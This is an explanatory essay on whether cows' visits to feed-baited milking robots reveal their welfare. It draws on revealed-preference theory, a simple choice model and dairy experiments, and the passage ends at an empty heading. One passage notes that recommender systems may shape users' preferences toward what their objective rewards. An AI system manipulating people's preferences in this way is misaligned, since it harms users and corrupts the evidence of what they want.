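# Inferring welfare from choices the system itself has baited

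## Choice, preference and welfare, and what a reward does to the evidence

An automatic milking system is a robot that milks cows one at a time. A cow walks into the stall, a mechanical arm attaches the milking cups, and a dispenser drops concentrate (energy-rich, palatable feed, usually pellets) into a trough by her head. Nobody drives her in, so the machine is also called a voluntary milking system.

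A cow's visit to the milking robot is a choice of some sort, but what it shows about her is harder to say. She may come because milking relieves the pressure in her udder, because she wants the pellets enough to put up with milking she dislikes, or because the barn offers little else to do. The robot's log has the same entry in each case. The pellets are a bait, a reward that a system attaches to an option so that choosers take it more often. An effective bait attracts cows that gain from the milking as well as cows that do not.

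To use the log as evidence of the cow's welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her, an observer has to infer what she prefers from what she chooses, and then infer her welfare from what she prefers. Economists and philosophers have long argued over both inferences, mostly with human shoppers in mind.

### From choice to preference

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what an agent chooses rather than from what it says or feels. The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea in 1938. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices alone whether a change in prices had left her better off. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, adds that Samuelson hoped to rebuild the theory of demand without utility, which economists of the time widely thought could not be measured.

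The theory requires the chooser to be consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, the basic condition is that if she picks X when Y is available, she never picks Y and rejects X from another menu containing both. Hendrik Houthakker strengthened this condition in 1950. An agent who meets the stronger version behaves as if she were maximising some utility function, and economists can estimate such a function from her past choices and use it to predict new ones.

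This framework does not require a human chooser. Lusk and Norwood (2011), in *Animal Welfare Economics*, ask why choices should reveal preferences in people but not in animals, and cite experiments in which pigeons and rats behaved much as consumer theory predicts.

The best-known objection comes from the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who argues in *Rational Fools* (1977) that the theory's conclusion is true by definition. The observer sees a person take x and leave y, says that she prefers x, and then defines her utility as a number that is higher for x. On those terms, anyone who chooses consistently is maximising her own utility, whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a political militant. Sen argues that if "preference" and "welfare" have their ordinary meanings, the approach "presumes both too little and too much": too little because there are other sources of information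 about what people prefer, and too much because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare is only one. In a later passage, reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he says economists expect a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, sum up what he thinks should be done and describe what he does.

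Choice and preference can differ, as the encyclopedia's example of a dinner guest shows. Erna can have the last apple in the bowl or nothing, and out of politeness she takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. Her appetite for apples is the same in both cases, but an observer who knew only her choices would have to call her inconsistent.

Choices also depend on beliefs. Beck repeats the case of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream. Anyone who inferred from this that Sam likes wasabi would make poor predictions about what Sam will choose to eat next.

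The worry that choice mixes welfare with duty applies less to a cow than to Erna, because a cow presumably does not enter a stall out of politeness or political commitment. The other points still apply. A cow can be wrong about what is in the trough, as Sam was about the spoon, and there is evidence about her welfare besides the visit, such as whether she kicks while the milking cups are on.

### From preference to welfare

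Even if the observer has identified the cow's preference correctly, whether satisfying it is good for the cow depends on what welfare is, and philosophers disagree about that. The standard classification, which *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), sorts their theories into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective-list theories.

For a hedonist, welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, the visit is good for the cow if the taste of the pellets and any relief in her udder outweigh the discomfort of the cups and the wait, after including any pleasure or pain the visit causes later in the day. Her choice is evidence of that balance only to the extent that she predicts it accurately.

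Desire theories tie welfare most closely to choice, since they hold that a life goes well to the extent that the agent gets what she wants. Few defenders of these theories count every desire, though, because people want things out of ignorance and want things that defeat their own ends. They usually count only considered preferences, which are those a person would have after calm reflection with the relevant information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to work out what those would be. The problem is more basic for a cow, because it is unclear what it would mean for her to reflect in this way at all.

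On an objective-list theory, some things are good for an agent regardless of her attitude toward them. If health is on the list, a cow who eagerly visits the system and goes lame from standing in the queue may be doing badly as a result of her own free choice.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* reports that the most common view is that one theory should cover both cows and people, but that some philosophers want a separate account for non-human animals. Either way, a choice is not the same thing as a benefit on any of the three theories, and inferring one from the other requires a further premise. The hedonist must assume that the animal forecasts accurately, the desire theorist that its wants are informed, and the objective-list theorist needs some reason to think that the animal is drawn to what is on the list.

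### Setting suspect choices aside

An economist can accept all this and still want choice to be the standard, for fear of what officials and experts would put in its place. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, make the most careful attempt to keep that standard. They split every choice situation into a set of options and an "ancillary condition", a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but that a planner acting on the person's behalf would ignore, such as which option is the default or what arbitrary number the person has just seen. They say that someone unambiguously chooses x over y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary condition. If her choices between two options conflict across conditions, the theory ranks neither above the other. The resulting relation has no cycles, so it can serve as a welfare criterion even though it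 leaves some pairs unranked.

If choices often conflict, many options may be left unranked. Bernheim and Rangel therefore also allow the analyst to discard choices in which the chooser misperceived her options because her attention or memory failed, she forecast the consequences wrongly, or she had been slow to learn from experience. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping off the kerb, although they know that traffic comes from the right, and nobody infers from this that the visitors want to be hit.

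Their other example is addiction. The brain has a system that learns which cues predict which rewards. On their reading of the neuroscience, repeated use of an addictive drug makes that system malfunction when the drug's cues are present. They would therefore be guided by the choices the addict makes away from those cues, such as commitments he makes in advance.

It is hard to say which choices are suspect. Suppose someone choosing today for tomorrow would pick y over x, but when tomorrow comes will pick x over y. One analyst might trust the earlier choice because the person made it away from temptation, while another might trust the later one because people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel concede that the pattern of choices cannot show which analyst is right. Asking the person which of her choices to respect only produces another choice, made at a particular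 time and in a particular condition. Counting how often she makes each choice does not help either, since she may see most clearly in the rare condition. Bernheim and Rangel therefore rely on outside evidence about how people process information, and on provisional labels for suspect choices, which a critic can remove to see whether the conclusion changes.

Under their scheme, the cow's pellets are not suspect. Their test for an ancillary condition is whether the feature would change if somebody else made the decision for her. The pellets would be the same if the farmer chose for her, so they are part of the option. They also class hunger as a state that matters for welfare, not as a distortion of choice. A cow who expects feed and gets it has misperceived nothing, so her choice stands. But she has chosen milking with pellets, which does not show whether she would choose milking alone.

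### A model of the visit

A little arithmetic makes this precise. Let m be the value to the cow of the milking itself, f the value of the feed, c the cost of the effort and waiting, and o the value of her outside option, the best thing she could do instead. She enters if

m + f − c > o.

Suppose a cow dislikes milking (m = −2), the feed is worth 6 to her (f = 6), the effort costs 1, and lying down in the straw is worth 2 (o = 2). The visit is worth −2 + 6 − 1 = 3, which is more than 2, so she goes in. Her neighbour likes milking (m = 2) and does not care much for the feed (f = 2). Her visit is worth 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, so she goes in as well. The two cows leave identical records, and each visit shows only that the sum is greater than o.

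The first cow's visit may still be good for her. If the numbers measure her welfare, she gains 1 by entering. We can't conclude from a negative m that she would be better off staying away, or from her visit that milking suits her.

With more data, the observer can estimate m more precisely. The rule implies that m is greater than o + c − f if a cow visits, and no greater if she refuses. Suppose the farmer varies the feed and finds that the first cow enters when it is worth 5.5 and stays away when it is worth 4.5. With c at 1 and o at 2, her m must lie between −2.5 and −1.5.

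Taking the feed away altogether is a removal test, and it is more informative when a cow keeps coming than when she stops. If she still comes, she must value milking at more than o + c, here 3, which is strong evidence that she gets something from it. If she stops, we learn only that milking is worth no more than 3 to her. Both cows above would stop, even though one of them likes milking.

In practice nobody knows c and o, so the feed level at which a cow changes her mind gives only the combined value m − c − o. To separate out m, an experimenter can offer the same stall and the same pellets, but on some occasions without milking. The first cow needs feed worth more than 5 to enter when she will be milked, and more than 3 when she will not. Effort and outside option are the same in both conditions and cancel, leaving 3 − 5 = −2, which is her m. The method assumes that she can tell in advance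 which kind of visit it will be, and that she is equally hungry each time. Prescott and colleagues ran similar experiments on dairy cows. Demand tests, which make a resource harder to get to see how much effort an animal will make for it, apply the same logic to c.

The rule also shows that a farmer can get more visits without offering anything more. When the feed is worth only 4, a visit is worth a net 1 to the first cow and the straw is worth 2, so she stays where she is. If the farmer raises the feed to 6, she enters and ends up with 3. If the farmer instead makes the barn worse, so that o falls to 0, she enters and ends up with 1. The two policies look equally successful in the log, but the first leaves her better off by 1 and the second leaves her worse off by 1, even though she chose correctly from the options she had in both cases.

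A real farm may do both at once, because cutting the ration outside the robot lowers o and also makes the cow hungrier, which raises the value of each pellet to her. Lusk and Norwood describe a study by Marian Dawkins that shows how much hunger can matter. Hens chose between a cage with litter but no food and a cage with food but a bare wire floor. Most chose the litter, unless Dawkins had deprived them of food beforehand.

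So far the numbers have stood for both what moves the cow and what is good for her, but these can also differ. Wanting is the drive to seek something and liking is the pleasure it gives, and an animal or a person can work hard for something that gives little pleasure. Suppose the first cow wants the pellets at 6 but enjoys them at only 3. She still enters, since wanting governs the approach. Her pleasure from the visit is −2 + 3 − 1 = 0, against 2 in the straw, so a hedonist would say that she has made herself worse off. The farmer could not discover this from any record of her visits, however finely the feed was varied. Bernheim and Rangel base their account of addiction on a fault in how the brain forecasts reward, and they leave open whether the same brain system has any part in pleasure.

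### Four ways to shape a choice

A system can attach a reward to the choices it records, but it can also remove alternatives, change what the agent wants, or select which agents remain, and each of these spoils the evidence in a different way.

A reward raises f and changes nothing else. It is the easiest to correct for because whoever added it can remove it.

Removing alternatives lowers o. A removal test is little help here because there may be no bait to remove, and a cow in a bare barn may keep visiting an unbaited robot simply because she has nothing better to do. A more useful test is to restore the alternatives and see whether she still visits.

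A preference shift changes what the agent wants, by altering m itself or the weight the agent gives to f. Months of pellets might teach a heifer to approach the stall for its own sake. She would then pass the removal test, and an observer who had not seen her earlier would conclude that she likes milking, without knowing that the feed had produced the liking. Whether this history should count against her present preference is a question about welfare that no test of her behaviour can answer. In people, acquiring a taste through training does not make it worthless.

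Selection can raise the share of willing animals without changing any individual. In a herd of ten, for example, six cows might come unprompted and four might be fetch cows, the farm term for animals that staff have to bring because they do not come often enough. If the farmer sells those four and buys four that come unprompted, the share of willing visitors rises from 60 to 100 per cent. Only a record of every cow that started in the herd would show that the rise came from replacing animals.

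All four are available to the software that now arranges much of what people read and watch. A recommender system selects and orders what a user sees, usually by predicting what that user will do. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) reproduces a simplified scoring formula for a social media feed in which a predicted like counts 1, a comment 3 and a share 10, with deductions for probable clickbait and fake accounts. The feed then shows the posts that score highest. Likes, shares and viewing time are forms of engagement, or recorded use, and they relate to the user roughly as visits relate to the cow. This parallel is an analogy, not a finding of either field.

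Preference learning is the wider practice of estimating what people want from their choices, ratings or comparisons, in order to train a system to provide it. Developers of AI assistants use it when they ask people which of two answers is better and train the model towards the preferred answers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces these methods back to revealed preference and sets out the choice rule that most of them assume. The probability of a choice is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably the chooser picks the better option. Under this rule, the cow enters with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(m + f − c − o))). With β at 1, both of the cows described earlier enter about 73 per cent of the time. A learner with unlimited data on their visits would recover the sum m + f − c − o very accurately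 but still could not tell the cows apart.

A recommender poses a further difficulty that a fixed ration of pellets does not, because it keeps adjusting what it offers as it learns. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that its predictions may improve because it has learned more about its users, because the users have changed, or because it has taught them to behave in ways its objective rewards.

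## Cows that enter a milking robot for feed

A milking robot is easier to analyse than a recommender, because it follows settings that the farmer enters and can look up. The first commercial robot went into use in 1992 (Bach and Cabrera, 2018, *Adapting Current Practices for Automatic Milking Systems*). By 2024 there were about 50,000 worldwide (Carroll, Fincham and colleagues, 2024, *Feed preference in lactating dairy cows for different pellet formulations*).

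### What happens at the robot

Each cow wears an electronic tag. When she steps up to the robot, the software reads the tag, looks up how much milk she gives and when she was last milked, and admits her or turns her away. According to *Milk production cow traffic and milking duration*, the cow decides whether to come to the milking yard, but the settings determine whether she is milked.

*The influence of the accessibility of concentrate on the behaviour of cows* (Ketelaar-de Lauwere, Ipema and colleagues, 1999) fully describes one Dutch barn, where the minimum interval between milkings was six hours. A cow that came back later than that got her concentrate first, and then the robot's arm attached the milking cups. Heifers in their first lactation got 1 kg and older cows got 1.3 kg. A cow that came back sooner had to leave without being milked or fed, which counts as a refused visit. Twice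 a day, staff fetched every cow that had not been milked for 18 hours or more.

Goldsmith (2025) explains in *Nutrition and Feeding Fundamentals in Automatic Milking Systems* that the robot's software uses a table to set each cow's daily feed allowance, based on factors such as her milk yield and stage of lactation. A screw then dispenses the pellets, which are measured by the number of turns rather than by weight. The robot doesn't check whether she eats them. Any pellets she leaves stay in the bowl, so the next cow may get a little feed even if she isn't due a ration.

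A count of milkings therefore leaves out many of the cows' visits to the robot. In a Belgian herd at pasture, Lessire, Hornick and Dufrasne (2022), in *Effect of Minimum Milking Interval on Traffic and Milk Production of Cows*, found that about one visit in three ended in refusal. The count also includes milkings that the cows did not choose. Bach and Cabrera report that two-thirds of the intervals between milkings in robot herds fall between 6 and 12 hours, but they warn that this includes cows that staff brought in. A Canadian survey they cite found that 4 to 25 per cent of cows needed fetching. The share depends partly on how long the farmer waits. A cow that would come by herself after 14 hours would be fetched on a farm that waits 12 hours but not on one that waits 18.

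A cow can also stay away for reasons that have little to do with milking. Cattle like to eat and rest together, but the robot milks them one at a time. Queues build up early and late in the day, and low-ranking cows wait longest. Bach and Cabrera think that unpleasant encounters in the queue make these cows less willing to come back. In the model of the visit, these factors are all part of c, the effort and waiting a visit requires. A timid cow with a full udder may therefore want to be milked and still have to be fetched.

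### Free and gated barns

In a free-traffic barn, cows can reach the feed trough and the beds without going near the robot, so the pellets in the stall are their main reason to visit it. In a gated barn, which the trade calls guided or forced traffic, one-way gates make a cow that is due for milking pass through the robot before she can eat at the trough. About 78 per cent of robot farms in the upper Midwest of the United States use free traffic, according to Carroll and colleagues. Gates can replace some of the pellets. Goldsmith reports that free-traffic farms typically give about 4 to 7 kg of concentrate per cow per day in the robot, and gated farms about 2 to 4 kg.

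When a gate keeps cows from the trough until they visit the robot, the whole meal becomes bait, and a cow's best alternative to visiting is to lie down hungry. Bach and Cabrera report that cows in gated barns are milked more often and at more regular intervals, but have less time at the trough and may rest less. They recommend free traffic, with staff fetching the cows that do not come to the robot.

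*Effect of food type and location on the attendance* (1998) reports an experiment with fourteen cows that had to walk through the robot to get from their beds to a feeding area. The robot milked them if at least four hours had passed since their last milking. For some periods the feeding area held forage, the bulky grass-based feed that makes up most of a cow's diet, and the concentrate was on the bed side. For another period the researchers swapped the two. The cows made 6.0 visits a day with forage behind the robot and 4.1 with concentrate there, but milkings rose only from 2.4 to 2.6. Visits without a milking doubled from 1.7 to 3.4 a day, so most of the extra visits were cows passing through the robot to reach the forage.

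The cows also spent less time eating forage when it was behind the robot, 209 minutes a day against 289, and tended to lie down for about an hour and a half less. A farmer who looked only at the visits would have judged that arrangement the more attractive one. In the same experiment, half the cows at a time received 1 kg of concentrate in the stall at milking. This made no difference to visits or milkings, because the food on the far side already drew the cows through the stall.

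Ketelaar-de Lauwere and colleagues tested a milder restriction on twenty cows that always had free access to forage. In one three-week treatment the cows could reach a separate concentrate feeder only through the robot, and in the next they could reach it from anywhere. They got pellets during milking in both. The cows averaged 3.0 milking visits and 7.7 feeder visits a day when the feeder was behind the robot, compared with 2.6 and 11.9 when access was free. They ate about the same amount in both treatments, but left more of their ration when they had to pass the robot to get it.

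The drop in feeder visits bears on the value of milking, m, because it shows that cows forgo something they like when the robot is in front of it. Isolating m would require comparing the same stall and pellets with and without milking. An older German study cited by Ketelaar-de Lauwere and colleagues comes even closer to that comparison. When cows were also milked in their concentrate feeder, their visits to it fell from 15.3 to 5.4 a day. The Dutch team suggest that cows may dislike the milking, the machine, the separation from the herd, or not knowing whether they will be milked.

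Those explanations are hard to tell apart. Milking takes several minutes, which makes a visit more burdensome for the cow in the stall and lengthens the wait for the rest, so c no longer cancels out of the comparison. Still, the figures make it hard to believe that cows as a group are keen on the whole procedure.

### Moving feed from the trough to the robot

Cows in a conventional herd get a complete diet at the trough. Most farms with milking robots hold back some of the concentrate to feed in the robot's stall, which leaves a partial mixed ration at the trough. Goldsmith says a common starting point is to mix this ration for a cow that gives about 7 kg less milk a day than the herd average. A cow that gives more milk than the ration is mixed for has to get the rest of her energy at the robot.

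Besides attracting cows, moving feed from the trough to the stall lets the robot give each cow the amount that suits her milk yield, which a shared trough cannot do. But it also makes staying away worse. Take the first cow of the earlier example (milking −2, effort 1, straw 2), who stayed where she was when the feed in the stall was worth 4. Suppose the farmer now moves feed worth another 2 from the trough to the stall. If she stays away, she has 2 − 2 = 0. If she visits, she has −2 + 6 − 1 − 2 = 1, where the last 2 is the trough feed she loses in either case. She therefore visits and ends up with 1, compared with 2 before the change, although the barn contains the same amount of feed.

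How much worse the trough ration becomes varies from farm to farm. Cows eat less at the trough when they eat more concentrate in the robot. Bach and Cabrera cite a calculation of 1.15 units less for each extra unit of concentrate, and Goldsmith gives a range of 0.5 to 1.5. In a small trial, Hare, DeVries and colleagues (2018), in *Does the location of concentrate provision affect voluntary visits*, gave eight cows either a rich trough ration with 0.5 kg of concentrate in the robot or a poorer one with 5.0 kg, and the cows produced the same amount of milk on both. A cow that eats all her pellets in the robot may therefore lose only the freedom to eat them elsewhere.

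A cow that does not collect the robot's pellets goes short, and she can be hungry even when the trough is full. According to *Dairy cows fed a low energy diet before dry-off*, cows on a low-energy diet showed signs of hunger although they could eat as much of it as they liked, and the most effort a cow would make to get concentrate differed greatly between the diets. The study concerned cows near the end of lactation, not robot herds in general, but it shows that lowering the energy content of the trough feed can make the same pellets more attractive.

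### Four experiments on milking and feed

Prescott, Mottram and Webster (1997), in *Relative motivations of dairy cows to attend a voluntary automatic milking system*, suggest two plausible reasons why a cow might want milking for its own sake. Her full udder may be uncomfortable, or she may have transferred her drive to suckle a calf to the machine. They point out that if either motive were strong enough, a robot would not need to offer feed.

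The same three researchers then tested this directly. *Relative motivations of dairy-cows to be milked or fed in a Y-maze* (1998) reports four experiments on cows with high and low milk yields. If udder pressure is the motive, high yielders should want milking more than low yielders do.

The first two experiments used a Y-maze, a passage that forks into two arms. Five times a day, three and a half hours apart, six high-yielding cows (about 34 litres a day) and six low-yielding cows (about 14 litres a day) could choose between an arm where they would be milked and one where they would not. In the third experiment, six high yielders chose between milking and 0.33 kg of pelleted concentrate, and they took the feed every time.

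The fourth experiment used a milking robot, which six high yielding and six low yielding cows could visit freely for 15 hours a day. At first the robot gave no feed. The researchers then compared this with giving concentrate in the robot, 4 kg a day for high yielders and 2 kg for low yielders. The table shows average milkings per cow per day, with the range in brackets.

| Choice offered | High yielders | Low yielders |
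|---|---|---|
| Maze: milking or no milking | 3.3 (0 to 5) | 2.1 (0 to 4) |
| Robot without feed | 1.2 (0 to 4.1) | 0.8 (0 to 3.6) |
| Robot with feed | 4.0 (0.3 to 6.6) | 1.6 (0 to 5.6) |

Feed more than tripled the high yielders' milkings, a statistically significant increase. The low yielders' milkings doubled, but this increase was not significant because there were so few cows and they differed so much from one another. The difference between high and low yielders was also not significant, either in the maze or at the robot when it offered no feed. The experiments therefore give only weak support to the idea that a fuller udder makes a cow keener to be milked. The high yielders' stronger response to feed does not establish this either, because they were getting twice as much feed.

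With no feed in either setting, the high yielders chose milking 3.3 times a day in the maze and 1.2 times a day at the robot. The model may explain the difference. In the maze, somebody has already brought the cow to the fork, and she has to walk down one arm or the other. The straw, the trough and her companions are not on offer, and the effort is roughly equal on both sides, so she should choose milking whenever m is above zero. To use the robot, she has to get up, walk over, perhaps wait, and give up whatever she was doing, so she should go only if m is greater than o + c. If o + c is 3, as in the earlier example, a cow that likes milking a little, at m = 2, would choose it at every fork in the maze but never visit the robot.

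That fits the drop from 3.3 to 1.2, but the set-ups also differed in other ways. High yielders at the robot gave 27.5 litres of milk a day, against 33.9 in the maze. The maze also offered each cow the choice five times a day, while cows at the robot had to go on their own initiative.

A cow that chose between the maze's two arms at random would be milked 2.5 times a day. High yielders were milked somewhat more often than that, and low yielders somewhat less. Under the choice rule that preference learning assumes, with β at 1, these choices correspond to an m of about 0.7 for high yielders and −0.3 for low yielders, relative to the empty arm, and both values are close to indifference.

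But an average near indifference may not describe any individual cow. If six cows each chose milking two times out of three, the average would be 3.3 a day. It would also be 3.3 if four cows always chose milking and two never did. The ranges in the table suggest that the cows did differ in this way. At least one high yielder came to the robot 4.1 times a day without feed, slightly more than the average for high yielders with feed, while one low yielder never came even when there were pellets. Prescott and colleagues conclude that milking may be rewarding to some cows and unpleasant to others, and that the motivation to be milked is weak overall.

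The third experiment is the easiest to overinterpret. Six cows always preferred a third of a kilo of pellets to milking, which shows that they valued the feed more than milking. It does not show that they disliked milking, just as a person who always picks cake over fruit may still like fruit. Together with the robot results, it does suggest that most of these cows entered the robot mainly for the feed.

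### More feed, and feed in other places

Over most of the range that farms use, offering cows more pellets does not bring them to the robot more often. Halachmi, Ofir and Miron (2005), in *Comparing two concentrate allowances in an automatic milking system*, tested an allowance of up to 7 kg a day against 1.2 kg at each visit, which they call the "candy concept". The roughly 100 cows in the study ate about 5 kg a day under the first regime and 3.5 kg under the second, but voluntary milkings did not differ significantly.

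Bach, Iglesias and colleagues (2007), in *Effect of Amount of Concentrate Offered in Automatic Milking Systems*, offered 115 cows up to 3 kg of concentrate a day in the robot for one 90-day period and up to 8 kg for another. The total ration was the same, so cows offered more in the robot were given less at the trough. If cows simply went where the feed was better, the larger allowance should have increased visits by making the robot more attractive and the trough less so. But voluntary milkings did not change, and neither did the number of cows that staff had to fetch.

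At pasture, a larger feed allowance in the robot has little or no effect on how often cows are milked. Lessire, Moula and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis*, pooled comparisons in which the allowances differed by at least 2 kg a day. Cows on the higher allowance had 0.12 more milkings a day (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.29). That is about one additional milking every eight days, for at least 16 kg of extra feed, and the true figure could be zero. A second analysis, which grouped the studies by type of farm, found a similar increase of 0.10, which was statistically significant. Shortening the minimum interval between milkings had a larger effect, 0.37 more milkings a day, though that figure depends on what the robot allows as well as what the cow wants.

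The 2022 trial by Lessire, Hornick and Dufrasne varied both the feed allowance and the minimum wait between milkings among 39 grazing cows. Cows allowed 4 kg of feed a day averaged 2.22 daily milkings, and those allowed 2 kg averaged 2.17. Among cows that had to wait six hours between milkings, the group with more feed came to the robot 3.68 times a day and the group with less came 3.25 times, but much of the difference was visits in which the robot refused to milk them. With a four-hour wait, the cows with more feed came slightly less often, so more feed did not always bring more visits. The trial does show that a robot's rules can keep part of a cow's response to feed out of the milking count, the figure farmers watch most closely.

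Several things could explain why additional feed has so little effect. The model predicts that once the pellets are worth enough to bring a cow in, raising their value further won't change her choice. Bach and Cabrera also calculate that a cow can eat at most 2.8 kg in an average stay of seven minutes, and cows leave more feed behind as the allowance rises. *Examining feed preference of different pellet formulations* (Carroll, Buse and colleagues, 2023) suggests that taste may matter more than quantity.

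If a herd visits the robot equally often for 3 kg and 8 kg of feed, the smaller ration is enough to outweigh whatever the cows dislike about the visit. But these trials don't show how much they dislike it, if at all. An experimenter has to reduce the ration towards zero to find out.

Researchers can also vary the bait by moving some of the feed out of the robot. AFBI, Northern Ireland's agricultural research institute, kept 48 cows indoors with one robot and two separate concentrate feeders that they could use freely. Half the cows got 80 per cent of their additional concentrate in the robot and 20 per cent at the feeders, and the other half got the reverse. The groups did not differ in milking visits, refused visits, milk yield or lying time. The cows that got most of their additional concentrate at the feeders visited them about eight times more per week and left about 190 g a day uneaten,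 against 380 g for the other group.

The trial showed that a farm can stop using most of the concentrate as a lure without losing visits, at least over the short period it covered. It did not show that the cows came for the milking. Most of their pellets were available elsewhere, but every cow still got some concentrate in the robot, and Halachmi's candy suggests that a little is enough to attract them.

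Two grazing studies tested feed amounts closer to zero. Shortall and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of concentrate supplementation on milk production*, compared about 0.5 kg a day with 2.7 kg in late lactation, and Jago, Davis and colleagues (2007), in *Supplementary feeding at milking and minimum milking interval effects on cow traffic*, compared no feed at milking with 1 kg. Lessire and colleagues list both as finding no difference in milking frequency. Taken alone, the second result would suggest that cows benefit enough from milking to come without bait.

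On pasture, however, fresh grass is often another bait, because cows pass the robot on the way to it. In the Belgian trial, gates at the robot's exit sent the cows to a new field twice a day, and half of all milkings took place in the hours around the change. The Australian research programme FutureDairy deliberately uses fresh feed to draw cows to the robot. Its *Three feeds a day with robotic milking* reports that cows came more often when farms offered the day's feed in three fresh portions, and 36 per cent fewer of them went 16 hours or more between milkings.

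How hungry the cows are for that grass also matters. In the pooled studies, cows that ate more than 17 kg of grass a day (dry matter) had 0.30 fewer milkings. During a drought in the Belgian trial, milkings rose by almost a third in a week when grass was running short, although nothing about the milking itself had changed. The researchers presume that the shortage drove the cows back to the robot. Visits fell the following week, again with no change to the milking, when grass was even scarcer but the weather was hot and the fields were up to a kilometre apart.

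## What cows did when the feed was taken away

Removing the pellets in a free-traffic barn, with no fresh grass beyond the robot, comes close to a true removal test. A cow that still comes to the robot must value milking at more than o + c, her outside option plus her effort. Two recent trials did this, one for six days at a time and the other until the cows stopped giving milk.

### Six days without feed

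*Influence of dairy cow personality traits on response to extended milking intervals* (Schwanke, Brasier and colleagues, 2025) reports a crossover trial of 31 cows in early lactation. The milking robot normally made each cow wait at least six hours between milkings and offered her up to 5.4 kg of concentrate a day. Every cow went through two treatments, in an order that varied between cows. One treatment removed the concentrate and kept the six-hour minimum, while the other kept the concentrate but raised the minimum to nine hours. The cows made 5.2 voluntary visits a day without concentrate and 7.3 with it.

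These results don't show that the feed accounts for the difference of 2.1 visits, or that a wish for milking accounts for the remaining 5.2. The treatments also differed in waiting time, and a longer wait can raise the number of visits by itself, because a cow that the robot turns away still has whatever reason brought her and may try again an hour later. Each attempt counts as a visit. In the Belgian grazing trial, Lessire and colleagues recorded 0.93 refused visits a day with a four-hour minimum wait and 1.23 with a six-hour one.

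Many of the visits cannot have included a milking. A minimum of six hours between milkings allows at most four a day, so at least 1.2 of the 5.2 daily visits ended without one. A nine-hour minimum allows about 2.7, so at least 4.6 of the 7.3 daily visits ended without one. The cows may have been milked more often in the treatment with fewer visits.

The trial's baseline combined the six-hour minimum with the concentrate, so comparing it with the days without concentrate would come closer to isolating the feed's effect. Jago and colleagues varied the feed and the minimum interval separately, with 27 cows at pasture. Removing 1 kg of barley a day cut visits from 5.4 to 4.6, but milkings hardly changed (1.7 with barley and 1.6 without), and staff did not have to drive in more cows. Doubling the minimum interval from six hours to twelve cut milkings from 1.9 to 1.4. On that farm, then, most of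 the visits added by the feed did not include a milking.

Feed can also affect how soon a cow comes forward. In *Influence of provision of concentrate at milking on voluntary cow traffic*, Scott, Thomson and colleagues (2014) timed 168 Australian cows in the yard in front of a robotic rotary, a turning platform that milks several cows at once. The cows waited about half as long before stepping onto the platform when it offered a little concentrate. Cows that got no feed still came, but they had already walked to the yard, and waiting there kept them off the grass, so their alternative to being milked was worse than lying on straw.

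The cows also differed a good deal from one another. Schwanke's team had scored each cow's temperament by putting her in an unfamiliar arena with a strange object and a strange person. A cow that scored one point higher for activeness made 2.2 fewer visits a day, which was about the same as the difference between the two treatments. The team found no sign that temperament changed how a cow responded to losing her feed.

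Six days is a short time to unlearn a routine, so a cow that came to the empty trough on the third day may simply have still expected feed there.

### Cows that could stop when they liked

The other trial lasted longer because it took place at the end of lactation. Farmers dry a cow off, meaning they stop milking her, some weeks before she calves so that her udder can recover. About three-quarters of American farms do this abruptly, milking her as usual one day and not at all the next. Her udder keeps filling and may leak or become painful.

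In *Smart milking, smarter cows*, Woodrum Setser, McGuire and colleagues (2026) let 15 cows at a university farm in Wisconsin decide when to stop being milked. They enrolled the cows about 74 days before calving. The cows had been getting an average of 3.6 kg of concentrate a day in the milking robot. From enrolment, the robot gave them none and staff no longer fetched them, but they could still eat as much of the trough ration as they liked. The researchers counted a cow as dry once she had stayed away from the robot for 72 hours, or had given no more than 4.5 kg of milk a day for three days running. Staff dried off any cow still being milked 40 days before calving.

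Twelve of the 15 cows met one of these criteria, eleven of them by staying away. They took 20.3 days on average, with a range of 10 to 32. The other three were still coming when staff stepped in, more than a month after their last pellets. Across all 15 cows, the average interval between visits rose from 9.6 hours on the first day to 25.1 hours on the last day of milking, while daily milk yield fell from 33.1 to 17.5 kg. Each cow also came at shorter intervals on days when she gave more milk (the correlation was −0.83, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

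This is better evidence that milking has some value to a cow than any count of visits to a baited robot. These cows had feed and beds within reach and nobody was pushing them, yet most kept coming for more than two weeks. The most obvious possible benefit is relief from a full udder.

If so, m is small just after milking and grows as milk builds up, and the cow sets off when m exceeds o + c. A cow that makes milk half as fast should then take twice as long to reach that point. In the trial, yield fell to 53 per cent of its starting level, so under this rule the interval should have lengthened from 9.6 to about 18 hours, but it lengthened to 25. The cows made about 13 kg of milk between visits at the start and about 18 kg at the end, though these calculations are rough because the intervals include visits at which the robot refused to milk. The cows let their udders get fuller before coming,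 as one would expect once the walk brought relief but no pellets.

In *A Novel Approach to Understand the Impact of Dry-off*, McGuire (2025) studied 30 cows that went dry either abruptly or after their milk had tapered off over two weeks. Once the robot had stopped milking them, the abrupt group came to it and were refused 1.70 times a day, compared with 1.08 for the tapered group. The abrupt group also leaked more milk, and their teats stood further apart on the third day, a sign of a swollen udder. But McGuire found no difference between the groups in how firm their udders were, how they reacted when someone pressed them, or how long they lay down. The tapered cows may also have come less because they had already learned that the robot often refused to milk them.

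### Falling milk as cause and as effect

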